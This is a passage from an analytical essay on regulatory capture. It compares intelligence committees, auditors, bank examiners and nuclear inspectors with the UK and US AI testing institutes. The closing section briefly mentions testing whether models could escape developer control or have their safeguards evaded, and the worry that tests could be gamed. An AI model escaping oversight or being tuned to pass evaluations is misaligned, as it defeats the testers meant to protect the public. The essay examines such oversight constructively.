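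The leaders of the judiciary committees also disagreed with each other. *House Committee Leadership* lists Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, as chairman of the House committee and John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, as its senior minority member. Conyers co-sponsored Amash's amendment, and Goodlatte voted against it. Their committee may have known less than the intelligence committee. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who served on it, told the House that the annual report the committee received on Section 215 that year was eight sentences long (Congressional Record, 2013).

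The surveillance court's judges were independent of the NSA and had jobs for life, but they heard only the government's side. They kept approving the phone-records program, yet they could be severe when the government admitted a mistake. Judge Walton restricted the program in 2009 after officials reported violations. In October 2011 Judge John Bates found part of the Section 702 program unconstitutional as the NSA then ran it, after learning that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program. Judges who had come to identify with the agency would probably have been more forgiving, so their record fits one-sided briefing better.

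Geoffrey Stone, a law professor with long ties to the American Civil Liberties Union, began his work on the President's Review Group as a skeptic of the NSA. In a speech to NSA staff in the spring of 2014, he said that he had been surprised to find an agency of high integrity with a deep commitment to the rule of law. This is the kind of conversion that people worry about when overseers get access. But Stone had also joined in recommending that the government stop holding the phone records, and he told the same audience that citizens should not trust the NSA. An overseer can therefore come to think well of an agency without deferring to it.

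The five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) come closest to an experiment, because they studied the same two programs at the same time. They largely agreed about the facts but voted three to two to end the phone-records program, and one could have predicted much of that split from their earlier careers. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, who wanted to keep the program, had both been senior officials in President George W. Bush's Justice Department. James Dempsey, who voted to end it, had spent years at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

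So reading the files seems to have led the board's members to agree on what the programs had achieved, while their verdicts still reflected the views they already held. This supports the "insiders know more" explanation for the factual questions and selection for the verdicts. It doesn't rule out that the committees came to defend the programs they oversaw. The board's members had never approved the phone-records program or spent years with the agency, and they had to publish their reasons. Any of these differences could explain why most of them were more critical than the committee leaders.

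### Why public statements mislead

People can easily overestimate how many overseers support a secret program. A defender can say that the program is lawful and saves lives without revealing how it works, but a critic usually has to describe it before anyone can understand the objection. Suppose twenty overseers learn of a program, and ten approve of it and ten object. If eight of the defenders speak publicly but only two of the critics find a lawful way to do so, 80% of the overseers a newspaper reader hears from will support the program, even though the group is evenly divided.

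In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter about a secret NSA surveillance program. He said he could not evaluate the program, partly because the rules stopped him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public learned of the letter only in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had exposed the surveillance. Until then, anyone judging him by the public record would have counted him as a silent supporter.

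Wyden faced the same restriction in March 2013. At an open hearing, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper said, and added, "not wittingly." Wyden had sent Clapper the question in advance and knew the answer was false, but he could not say so in public. The leak in June showed the public that it was false.

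Secrecy also limits what defenders can say. Shortly before the House took up the Amash amendment, Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican on the House committee, complained that committee members sometimes found it hard to talk openly even about the safeguards. But critics have to ask executive branch officials for permission to disclose facts, while those same officials can declassify the facts that defenders want to use, as they did that summer with the second court order and the summaries of the plots.

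Closed meetings also hide some of the criticism made by overseers who defend an agency in public. A chair may praise the NSA on television and then harshly criticize its director in a closed meeting. The public record can therefore make her look more deferential than she is, and make overseers as a group look more united than they are.

Votes avoid part of this problem, since a member can vote against a program without explaining why.

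### Committee members and the Amash vote

Rogers told the House on 24 July 2013 that "those who know it best support the program". All 21 members of his own committee, the House Intelligence Committee, then voted on the amendment by Amash and Conyers. According to the Congressional Record, only two of the committee's nine Democrats, Adam Schiff of California and Ed Pastor of Arizona, voted for it. None of the twelve Republicans, whom Liang (2013) names in *GOP Intel*, did.

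House Republicans voted 134 to 94 against the amendment, while Democrats supported it by 111 to 83, according to The Hill. Excluding committee members, 94 of 216 Republicans (44%) and 109 of 185 Democrats (59%) voted in favour. At those rates, about five of the committee's twelve Republicans and five of its nine Democrats would have supported the amendment, but only two members did, both Democrats. If the committee had been drawn at random from each party, a result at least this lopsided would have occurred about once in a thousand draws for the Republicans and three times in a hundred for the Democrats.

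But party leaders do not choose committee members at random. They may have picked people who were generally hawkish on national security, and an earlier vote can help check this. Ideally, this would be a vote on surveillance from before each member joined the committee. A less direct check is a vote held a little over an hour earlier on the same day, on an amendment by Schiff. It would have barred spending after 2014 under the 2001 authorisation for the use of military force, the legal basis for the war against al-Qaeda. The amendment concerned security and executive power, but not the phone records.

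| Members | For ending bulk collection | For Schiff's limit on military force |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Committee Republicans | 0 of 12 (0%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Other Republicans | 94 of 216 (44%) | 28 of 215 (13%) |
| Intelligence Committee Democrats | 2 of 9 (22%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Other Democrats | 109 of 185 (59%) | 149 of 185 (81%) |

The committee's Republicans were slightly more willing than their colleagues to limit the president's power over military force. Its Democrats were 14 percentage points less willing, though in a group of nine, one vote changes the figure by 11 points. The gaps on phone records were far larger, at 44 points for Republicans and 37 for Democrats.

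Some individual votes fit the same pattern. Of the 28 Republicans outside the committee who supported Schiff's limit, 26 then voted to end bulk collection. The two committee Republicans who supported the limit, Michele Bachmann of Minnesota and Tom Rooney of Florida, voted to keep the phone-records program. Bachmann also spoke for the program, arguing that a phone book held more information about each American than the NSA's database did.

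General hawkishness therefore does not explain the committee's vote well, but several other explanations remain possible. Party leaders could have selected members for their views on intelligence, which a vote on military force would not reveal. Most of the members had been on the committee when Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, so they had a stake in the program. They had also heard the NSA's account of its successes, which in July 2013 still included 54 plots, and may have been persuaded by it. Committees also generally dislike having outsiders rewrite their programs on the House floor. Rogers promised to add privacy protections in his own committee's bill that autumn, and Ruppersberger called the amendment "the wrong legislative vehicle".

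Four members had joined the committee that year: Pastor, Jim Himes of Connecticut, Terri Sewell of Alabama and Mike Pompeo of Kansas, whose appointment the House Intelligence Committee (2013) announced on 8 February. After about half a year of access, three of the four voted to keep the program. That is too soon for the kind of identification that builds up over years, and they had not approved the program as members of the committee. Either selection or a few persuasive briefings would explain their votes, but four people are too few to decide between these explanations.

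The same roll call contains better evidence of selection among later leaders. Tom Cotton, a first-term Arkansas Republican who was not on the intelligence committee, gave the closing speech for the program. He told the House that it had stopped "dozens of terrorist attacks", much as Ruppersberger had in June. Cotton became chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2025. Mike Turner of Ohio and Rick Crawford of Arkansas, who later chaired the House committee, also voted to keep the program in 2013, before either had joined the committee. None of the three needed years of classified briefings to support the program. But 56% of the Republicans outside the committee voted the same way, so three of them picked at random would all have done so nearly one time in five.

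Schiff is a counterexample on the Democratic side. He had several years of access and still voted against the NSA's most controversial program, and Pelosi later made him the committee's senior Democrat.

Neither LegBranch's nor MapLight's analysis of the Amash vote tests the effect of access. A better study would follow the same legislators from before they joined the committee until after they left. It would compare them with colleagues who had similar voting records and wanted a seat but did not get one. If the two groups diverged only after one gained access, selection would be a much weaker explanation.

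### Feinstein and the CIA

Feinstein is the most useful leader to follow over time because she both defended and attacked the agencies. She was angry in October 2013 about spying on allied leaders, but her anger lasted only a few weeks in public and concerned activities she said officials had not told her committee about. Her dispute with the CIA over its interrogation of prisoners lasted for years.

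The committee began investigating after the *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff read the agency's own cables, which recorded far harsher treatment than officials had described to members. In March 2009, soon after Feinstein became chair, the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation. Its staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records and examined twenty of the cases that the agency had cited most often as successes of its harsh methods. They found the agency's account of every one wrong in fundamental respects.

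In a Senate floor speech in March 2014, Feinstein accused the CIA of searching computers her staff were using for the investigation. That summer, the agency's inspector general confirmed that CIA employees had improperly accessed them. Feinstein published the report's summary that December over strong objections from the agency and many Republicans.

This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that years of access had made her loyal to the intelligence agencies. The difference in her sources explains it better. On interrogation, her staff could compare officials' claims with what their colleagues had written at the time, but on the phone records the committee had apparently relied on briefings.

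Whether Feinstein had approved each program would explain the difference just as well. The CIA did not brief the full committee on the interrogation program until September 2006, on the day President Bush revealed it to the public and after nearly all the prisoners had passed through it. Feinstein had never approved that program, so exposing it did not implicate her, but she had helped renew the legal authority for collecting the phone records. Separating the two explanations would require a program that she had approved and whose raw files her staff later read.

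Feinstein eventually changed her position on the phone records, as did Rogers and Ruppersberger. In January 2014 President Obama announced that he would end the program in its existing form. In March Rogers and Ruppersberger introduced a bill that would have left the records with the telephone companies, an option that Feinstein's committee had rejected the previous autumn. In June 2015 Feinstein voted for the USA Freedom Act, which did much the same.

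The leaders resisted this change when Wyden and Amash demanded it and when the Review Group recommended it, and accepted it only after the president had. That timing suggests they took their lead from the executive branch. But they may have been waiting for better evidence, since PCLOB published its detailed findings in the same month as Obama's speech.

### The British committee in 2007 and 2018

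Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated the same subject twice, with very different results. *Rendition* (2007) examined whether British agencies had taken part in the American practice of secretly moving terrorism suspects to countries where they risked torture. The committee found no evidence that the agencies had been complicit in any such operation, though they had been slow to recognise what the Americans were doing.

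The committee, chaired by Dominic Grieve, a Conservative former attorney general, published *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition: 2001–2010* in 2018. The report described British conduct that the committee considered inexcusable. It counted 232 cases in which British officers kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that those services were mistreating a prisoner. In 28 cases, they suggested or planned rendition operations, or agreed to ones that others proposed. In at least 13 cases, British personnel witnessed mistreatment.

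A 2013 law had since made the committee a committee of Parliament and strengthened its right to demand information from the agencies. For the second inquiry, it examined about 40,000 original documents. The government still refused to let it question officers who had held junior posts at the time, and Grieve's committee ended the inquiry early rather than continue on those terms.

Most of the committee's members had changed between the two inquiries, so the change of verdict does not show that overseers become tougher with time. One member, the Conservative Michael Ancram, later Lord Lothian, served during both. He had far more experience of the agencies by 2018, and he joined in a much harsher report. His case and Feinstein's investigation of the CIA suggest that the records an overseer can see matter more than how long she has known the agency. The committee's 2007 finding of no evidence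 was honest as far as anyone knows, but much of the evidence was in files the committee had not read.

Criticising the agencies had also become easier by 2018, because the ministers responsible for the early cases had left office and court cases had already exposed some of what happened.

### The renewals of Section 702 in 2024 and 2026

By the 2020s the argument over Section 702 was mainly about Americans' messages that the NSA had collected while targeting foreigners. The FBI could search for those messages without a warrant, and an opinion the surveillance court released in 2023 showed that the FBI had misused this power on a very large scale. Nearly everyone in authority agreed that the program was useful, so overseers' views on requiring a warrant are a better sign of how they weigh the agencies' interests than their views on the program itself.

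The two House committees that oversaw the program disagreed about warrants. In December 2023 the Judiciary Committee voted 35 to 2 for a bill that would have required them for most such searches. The Intelligence Committee unanimously approved a bill without that requirement. In April 2024 a warrant amendment failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie, and Congress renewed the program for two years.

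Mike Turner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, and Jim Himes, its senior Democrat, opposed the warrant. Jim Jordan and Jerrold Nadler, who held the same posts on the Judiciary Committee, supported it. Eleven years earlier, in 2013, Turner and Himes had voted to keep the phone-records program, while Jordan and Nadler had voted to end it. None of the four had switched sides between the agencies and their critics, though Turner had joined the Intelligence Committee in between and Himes had served on it throughout.

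That is what selection predicts. It is weaker evidence against the view that access changes people, because Himes had received about half a year of briefings before he cast the earlier vote. Jordan and Nadler also had plenty of information about Section 702 through the Judiciary Committee. The committees' usual business may matter, since Judiciary members spend much of their time on courts and civil liberties, while Intelligence members hear mostly about threats.

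The renewal two years later went worse for the program's supporters. *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026) reports that seven Senate Republicans voted in early June 2026 to block debate on a bipartisan deal. On 11 June, a short extension that needed a two-thirds majority failed in the House by 198 to 218. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that only seven Democrats supported it and 19 Republicans opposed it. The authority then expired for the first time, although CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reports that people disagreed about what a lapse would mean in practice.

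These votes are hard to read as judgments on surveillance. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* reported that day that an uproar over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence was already threatening the extension. A Democrat could have valued the program and still refused to renew it under Pulte.

In November the Democrats won the House, and Himes and Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, pressed to renew the program before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming majority would probably have reformed the program. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), privacy advocates said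 the two men were ignoring the voters.

Himes and Warner wanted to restore a power to a president of the other party, so party loyalty cannot explain their position. Their position also does not show that they were deferring to the agencies. PCLOB had found the program valuable under two different sets of members, and someone who had read its reports could reasonably fear a long lapse. That fear makes it harder to justify their hurry to act before a more critical Congress arrived, because the new majority could have renewed the program with a warrant requirement. The hurry suggests that they wanted to protect the program's current rules as well as the program itself. Himes had been voting that way on surveillance since his first year on the committee.

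## Evidence from bank examiners, auditors and nuclear inspectors

The votes Himes and Warner cast don't show whether they felt part of the agencies they oversaw. Accounting researchers have asked auditors directly whether they feel part of the companies they audit. Auditors examine a company's books for its investors, see its confidential records, and receive their fee from the company. The evidence on bank examiners and nuclear inspectors is less direct and comes mostly from internal reviews and staffing rules, but it concerns people who may spend years inside the institutions they check.

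### Asking auditors how close they feel to a client

Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*. Auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred position. Auditors who had more experience or identified more strongly with their profession were less likely to do so.

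Psychologists usually measure identification with a short questionnaire. A common version, which Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992, has six statements, including "When someone criticises the organisation, it feels like a personal insult" and "When I talk about the organisation, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'". Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement, for example from 1 to 5, and their score is the average. In a typical study of auditors, the researchers then describe a dispute over a client's accounts and ask the auditors how likely they would be to accept the client's view. They use a regression to estimate how that answer varies with the identification score.

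Suppose the regression gives a hypothetical standardised coefficient of 0.2. An auditor whose identification is one standard deviation above average, which puts her in roughly the top sixth, would be 0.2 standard deviations more willing than average to give way. That would put her at about the 58th percentile of the profession for willingness. She would be more willing than a randomly chosen auditor of average identification about 56% of the time. An effect of this size would matter across thousands of audits, but it would be too small to predict what one auditor, or one committee chair, would do.

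In a sample of 252, an even smaller effect, a simple correlation of about 0.12, is statistically significant by the usual test. Bamber and Iyer's survey is therefore better evidence that the link exists than that it is large.

Researchers have found the same link in Sweden. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, surveyed 141 auditors at firms outside the "Big 4" that dominate the industry. The results supported the prediction that auditors who identify more with a client are more likely to give way to it and to let audit quality lapse in other ways. *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics* reports a survey of 152 experienced Swedish audit partners, who imagined negotiating with their largest client. Those who identified more with the client were more likely to say they would open by conceding or compromising.

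These surveys are limited because the auditors described their own feelings and often predicted their own behaviour in imaginary disputes. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an auditor may come to like and trust a client that has kept honest books for ten years. In that case, her readiness to accept its position would be partly a reasonable response to its record, as some legislators said their support for the NSA was.

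*Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, by Herda and Lavelle, distinguished feeling close to a client (identification) from caring about it (commitment). Identification reduced auditors' objectivity, while commitment increased it. An overseer can therefore want an agency to succeed without becoming lenient toward it, which describes Johnson's "guardians" fairly well.

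Auditors can also yield to a client without identifying with it. Neidermeyer and co-authors (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden about "transformational" leadership, the kind that inspires people to follow. Auditors who saw a client's leaders this way were less objective, and identification with the client explained only part of the effect. By analogy, a charismatic agency director might win over a committee whose members never think of themselves as part of the agency.

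### Identification without a long relationship

The surveys cannot easily separate the effects of identifying with a client from those of working together for years. Tim Bauer avoided this problem in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (2015) by running two experiments in which the auditors had no history with the client. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client because they shared its values agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment, unless Bauer had reminded them of their professional identity. In his thesis on the same subject, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, he argued that a strong professional identity helps only if something readily calls it to mind.

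Bauer concluded that auditors can identify with a client quickly, which raises doubts about whether rotating auditors keeps them independent. A new auditor who shares the client's values may be no more independent than the last one.

The result also makes the evidence from the Amash vote harder to interpret. Most of the House Intelligence Committee's newest members backed the phone-records program in that vote. They had not served long enough to form an attachment that grows over years, but perhaps long enough to form the quick kind that Bauer studied. But people bring their values to the job, so it is hard to tell an overseer who identifies with an agency because she shares its values from one whom party leaders chose for those values.

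Open pressure seems to make overseers stricter. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes experiments in which German and American auditors became less willing to accept aggressive accounting as they felt more pressure from the client. Goldwater and Shelby likewise grew tougher after an intelligence director misled or snubbed them. Steven Salterio, one of the researchers, said he had never met an auditor who wanted a bribe, but had met many "who really identify with client management".

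### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former investment banker, to work out what the New York Fed should learn from the crisis. Beim spent the summer on this with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents.

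In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), Beim told a Senate subcommittee that he and his colleagues had found two kinds of deference. Officers deferred to their superiors as if they were in an army, and the organisation as a whole deferred too much to the banks. As a result, supervisors looked for problems and followed them up less aggressively. Fear of speaking up was a very frequent theme.

The two kinds reinforced each other. According to Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim's report described managers who watered down findings through consensus decisions and layers of vetting. Excessive secrecy gave gatekeepers power, which they used to protect the banks. So an examiner with no sympathy for the bank could write a tough finding and see it weakened before it reached anyone who could act on it.

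One supervisor said in the review, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that Beim refused when senior officers asked him to remove the remark, and that he thought they were embarrassed.

Beim's review is valuable because insiders were describing their own institution. But it was not a survey of examiners, and it was written after the crash. In hindsight, a supervisor who only misjudged a risk can look like one who was afraid to raise it.

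Beim testified that he had found widespread timidity at the New York Fed in enforcing rules that the banks disliked, but no evidence that it put the banks' interests above the public's. He called this timidity the "weak form" of capture, to distinguish it from regulation that companies want because it keeps prices high or competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use "weak" in a different sense.

None of Beim's explanations for the timidity requires examiners to identify with a bank. Examiners get ahead by agreeing with their bosses, and he believed that able regulators in mid-career all have some hope of a better-paid job in the industry. They also depend on the banks to explain what the banks are doing. Beim had seen this when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust. He began building a business in swaps, a kind of derivative, in 1979, and about a year later the New York Fed asked to send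 a team to learn about them. After he had spent several hours explaining, the officials still had only an elementary understanding.

Beim said that examiners can demand data but need bankers to explain it, and that bankers explain more to people they get on with. A confrontational examiner gets only the data. Congressional staff have the same problem with the intelligence agencies, which can also withhold facts more easily than banks can.

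### The Segarra recordings

In September 2014 the radio programme *This American Life* and the news organisation ProPublica published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made. She had worked on the team that supervised Goldman Sachs, and the New York Fed had dismissed her in 2012. In Beim's summary, the recordings captured Mike Silva, the team's leader, telling colleagues he would press Goldman hard and then being very timid when the time came to do it.

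The recordings are better evidence of behaviour than any questionnaire, because most of the speakers did not know that outsiders would hear them. They are also evidence against the simple explanation that examiners come to identify with the banks they oversee. Silva apparently thought that Goldman deserved a hard time and said so in private. If he then held back, that could be better explained by nerves, his superiors or the need for the bank's cooperation than by a belief that the bank was right.

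Beim had worked with Silva on the 2009 review and thought him conscientious, but suspected that career hopes had influenced him, since Silva left for GE Capital in 2013. The move is weak evidence of his motives in dealing with Goldman, because many supervisors eventually take jobs in finance. The recordings are also limited as evidence, because a dismissed employee made them, journalists chose which parts to broadcast, and nobody recorded a comparable team elsewhere.

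The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for her performance. The affair led to the Senate hearing that November at which Beim testified. By then, as he understood it, the Federal Reserve was moving more supervisory authority from the regional banks to Washington.

This change would help if on-site teams had grown too close to their banks, because people with no daily contact would make more of the decisions. Beim thought the change was a mistake. His review had blamed hierarchy and excessive vetting, so he wanted junior officers to have more authority and be rewarded more for disagreeing. Moving decisions upward could reduce the banks' influence over examiners but make it harder for an outspoken examiner to get a finding through.

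### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own staff at power plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the practice began as a pilot in 1974 and reached every operating site by 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident sped up its expansion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites on-site inspection of banks and nuclear plants as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies.

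In 1980, when resident inspectors were still new, members of Congress worried that one inspector might not know enough to oversee a whole plant, and that frequent contact with plant staff might make inspectors lose their objectivity (NRC, 1999). These worries call for opposite remedies, because an inspector needs time to learn a plant but may grow fond of its staff during that time.

The NRC tries to limit resident inspectors' fondness for plant staff. Inspectors usually live near their plants, but the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, according to its *Resident Inspector Program* (2022). They must also tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors.

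Managers also watch for bias. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward a plant, judged by patterns in an inspector's conduct. Managers should observe each inspector on site at least once a year if practicable. They ask, among other things, whether she independently checks information from the plant, and they record her objectivity in her annual review. Each resident inspector must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, so she can compare it with her own.

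Senior managers also ask people at the plants what they think of how the NRC regulates them. This may reveal antagonism, but it is a poor way to detect partiality, because people at a plant have little reason to complain about an inspector who is too lenient.

A dispute at the NRC shows that a regulator can give way without daily contact with industry. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), industry representatives met NRC managers privately in August 2019 and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fault that can cause fires. A manager stopped the tests the same day. The manager agreed with the industry's objection to the test procedures, but the NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, duplicating about $377,000 in costs. Limits on how long an inspector may stay at a plant would not have applied to the senior managers who gave way.

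### Rotation, tenure and cooling-off periods

The NRC has guarded against familiarity mainly by limiting how long an inspector may stay at one plant, but it has relaxed that limit twice. It first raised the maximum from five years to seven because of its budget (NRC, 1998). In September 2025, the commissioners raised it to ten because they could not fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). They asked for a later assessment of how this and other changes affected recruitment and retention. Such an assessment would not show whether inspectors find fewer faults in their ninth year at a plant than in their third.

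Staffing is a real safety concern, though. The NRC (1997) found that its residents were less experienced on average than in the past, and that the number leaving the program had risen in each of the previous four years. A strict limit can leave a plant with a newcomer or no resident at all.

Before the 2025 decision, the NRC asked other agencies with staff in the field how they handled the problem. The NRC's *Benchmarking* reports that none was concerned about objectivity.

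| Agency | Staff posted on site | Limit on length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations | Seven years at the time; now ten |
| Department of Energy | Facility representatives, from 13 field offices | None; most stay at one facility for their whole career |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | 10 resident inspectors at five sites | None since 2022; earlier guidance was three to five years |
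| Department of Agriculture | More than 6,500 food inspectors | None; most move to other posts after four years |

The comparison shows that long postings are common, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. An agency whose inspectors had slowly become too friendly would probably also report no concern, because the people answering might not have noticed. The safety board dropped its limit after weighing objectivity against the need to keep posts filled. The NRC reported no test of how its inspectors performed.

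The NRC also relaxed its approach to repeat postings in 2024, when it changed one part of its manual to let inspectors return to the same plant with no other assignment in between. Another part still limited each tour to seven years. The inspector general's office looked into a complaint about an inspector who had completed one tour, worked for several years on matters involving the plant's operator, and then taken a second tour at a neighbouring plant with the same operator. The office found that the posting broke no rule, but that the guidance was inconsistent and could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The manual that the NRC (2026) issued in June is stricter on this point, requiring at least four years of other assignments and a written justification before an inspector returns to a plant.

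The auditor studies are of some help in choosing a limit. Bamber and Iyer found that more experienced auditors gave way to clients less, but they meant experience in the profession, not years with one client. Rotation between plants preserves professional experience while limiting time at any one plant. The House Intelligence Committee's term limit is cruder, as Johnson complained, because a member who reaches it usually leaves intelligence oversight, and the committee loses both her general experience and her knowledge of the agencies. But if Bauer is right that identification can form at once, even well-designed rotation won't prevent all of it.

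Cooling-off periods, which bar overseers from joining the industry for a time after they leave, address career hopes instead. When Beim testified, the American cooling-off period for bank examiners was one year. It applied to people who had served as senior examiners for at least two months of their final year, and it barred them only from the banks they had examined in that role. Beim thought revolving-door laws had too many loopholes to have much effect, and proposed barring all regulators from the whole regulated industry for three years. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between AI companies and their auditors.

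Beim's proposed ban would remove the reward he thought mattered most, but he did not compare examiners' behaviour with and without such a ban. It would also make the job less attractive to the able people he wanted regulators to hire. It would not help an examiner who is timid because her boss is, or because she needs the bank to explain its trades.

### Overseers who cannot consult outsiders

Auditors and nuclear inspectors have more people to check their judgement against than members of an intelligence committee do. Auditors have written professional standards and colleagues who apply them. Most nuclear inspection reports are public, so outsiders can challenge them. One critic complained to the NRC's inspector general that a plant's report listed no documents to support a check on an emergency generator. The inspector general's office confirmed that inspectors had done the work, but found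 that reports across the country varied in detail. The public could not have made a similar complaint about the NSA's 2011 briefings because they were classified.

In both Bamber and Iyer's survey and Bauer's experiments, professional identity made auditors less likely to side with their clients. Legislators have no comparable shared profession of oversight, and secrecy keeps them from consulting most of the outside experts who might remind them of a different standard. Legislators who come to identify with an agency therefore probably have less to counteract that identification.

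Other differences suggest a weaker effect. Committee members see intelligence officials far less often than a resident inspector sees plant staff, and the NSA does not pay them, whereas a company pays its auditor. They also answer to voters and party leaders, who may want them to be tough. The auditor studies therefore make it plausible that identifying with the agencies affects intelligence overseers, but they give no reliable estimate of how much.

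Bank examiners are the closest match, because they work with confidential information and rely on the banks to interpret it. The public evidence about them is also incomplete. Beim wrote his report for the New York Fed alone, and it became public only because a commission investigating the financial crisis obtained it and posted it online. Segarra's recordings came out because she had made them in secret. An examiner who privately forced a bank to fix a dangerous practice would probably have left no public record, so these cases cannot show how common deference is.

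## Whether government AI testing institutes defer to the companies they test

Like bank examiners, the officials who test unreleased AI models see confidential material and often need the people they are checking to explain it. Unlike a bank, an AI company can refuse to be examined by withholding its next model. The two best-known government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both rely on this voluntary access. This gives them a reason to be polite to the companies that is separate from any effect of seeing confidential material.

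### What the two institutes do

AISI began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree that British officials could test their latest models before release. Sunak recalls the three men telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating faster than even they had expected, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The companies thus helped persuade the government that it needed a tester.

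Sunak set up the institute that November. Its staff test whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, whether it could escape its makers' control, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. The Biden administration started the American institute at the same time and called it the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By November 2026 the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

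| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | A British government department | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About eight times CAISI's | $10 million |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Public reports on named models in late 2026 | Continuing | Stopped |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) says that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful developers before it won the 2024 election, but it has not given AISI the power to demand models. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept testing voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says companies may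 have to plan for up to 30 days of government access before a release. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days.

AISI's officials learned early that they had little leverage. In 2023 the government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, and the companies refused to consider it. TIME reports that officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They also concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more than winning the argument. The companies did agree not to log AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. This was a useful protection, since some researchers had worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them.

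### The language of partnership

Neither institute is a regulator, and the British government said this of AISI when it introduced the institute in 2023. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and presented them as collaborations on research and testing. During 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which covered economic growth and public services as well as safety. AISI announced its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind under the title "Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind".

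On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls them "expanded industry collaborations" and describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". It lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes. The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements continued under revised terms. According to MeriTalk, CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

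That summer the administration drew up a wider framework for vetting models and invited companies to Washington to review a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to make the framework public. By September, prominent groups on the left and right had jointly asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Sharing the framework with companies while withholding it from the public is a better reason for suspicion than the word "partnership", which officials use for almost anyone who cooperates with them.

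### Mandate, dependence and identification

An institute can sound friendly to AI companies because its government has told it to help them. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he charged it with guarding against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technology by foreign governments. A CAISI official who argues in Brussels against a European rule on AI models is therefore following instructions, and anyone who replaced her would have the same ones.

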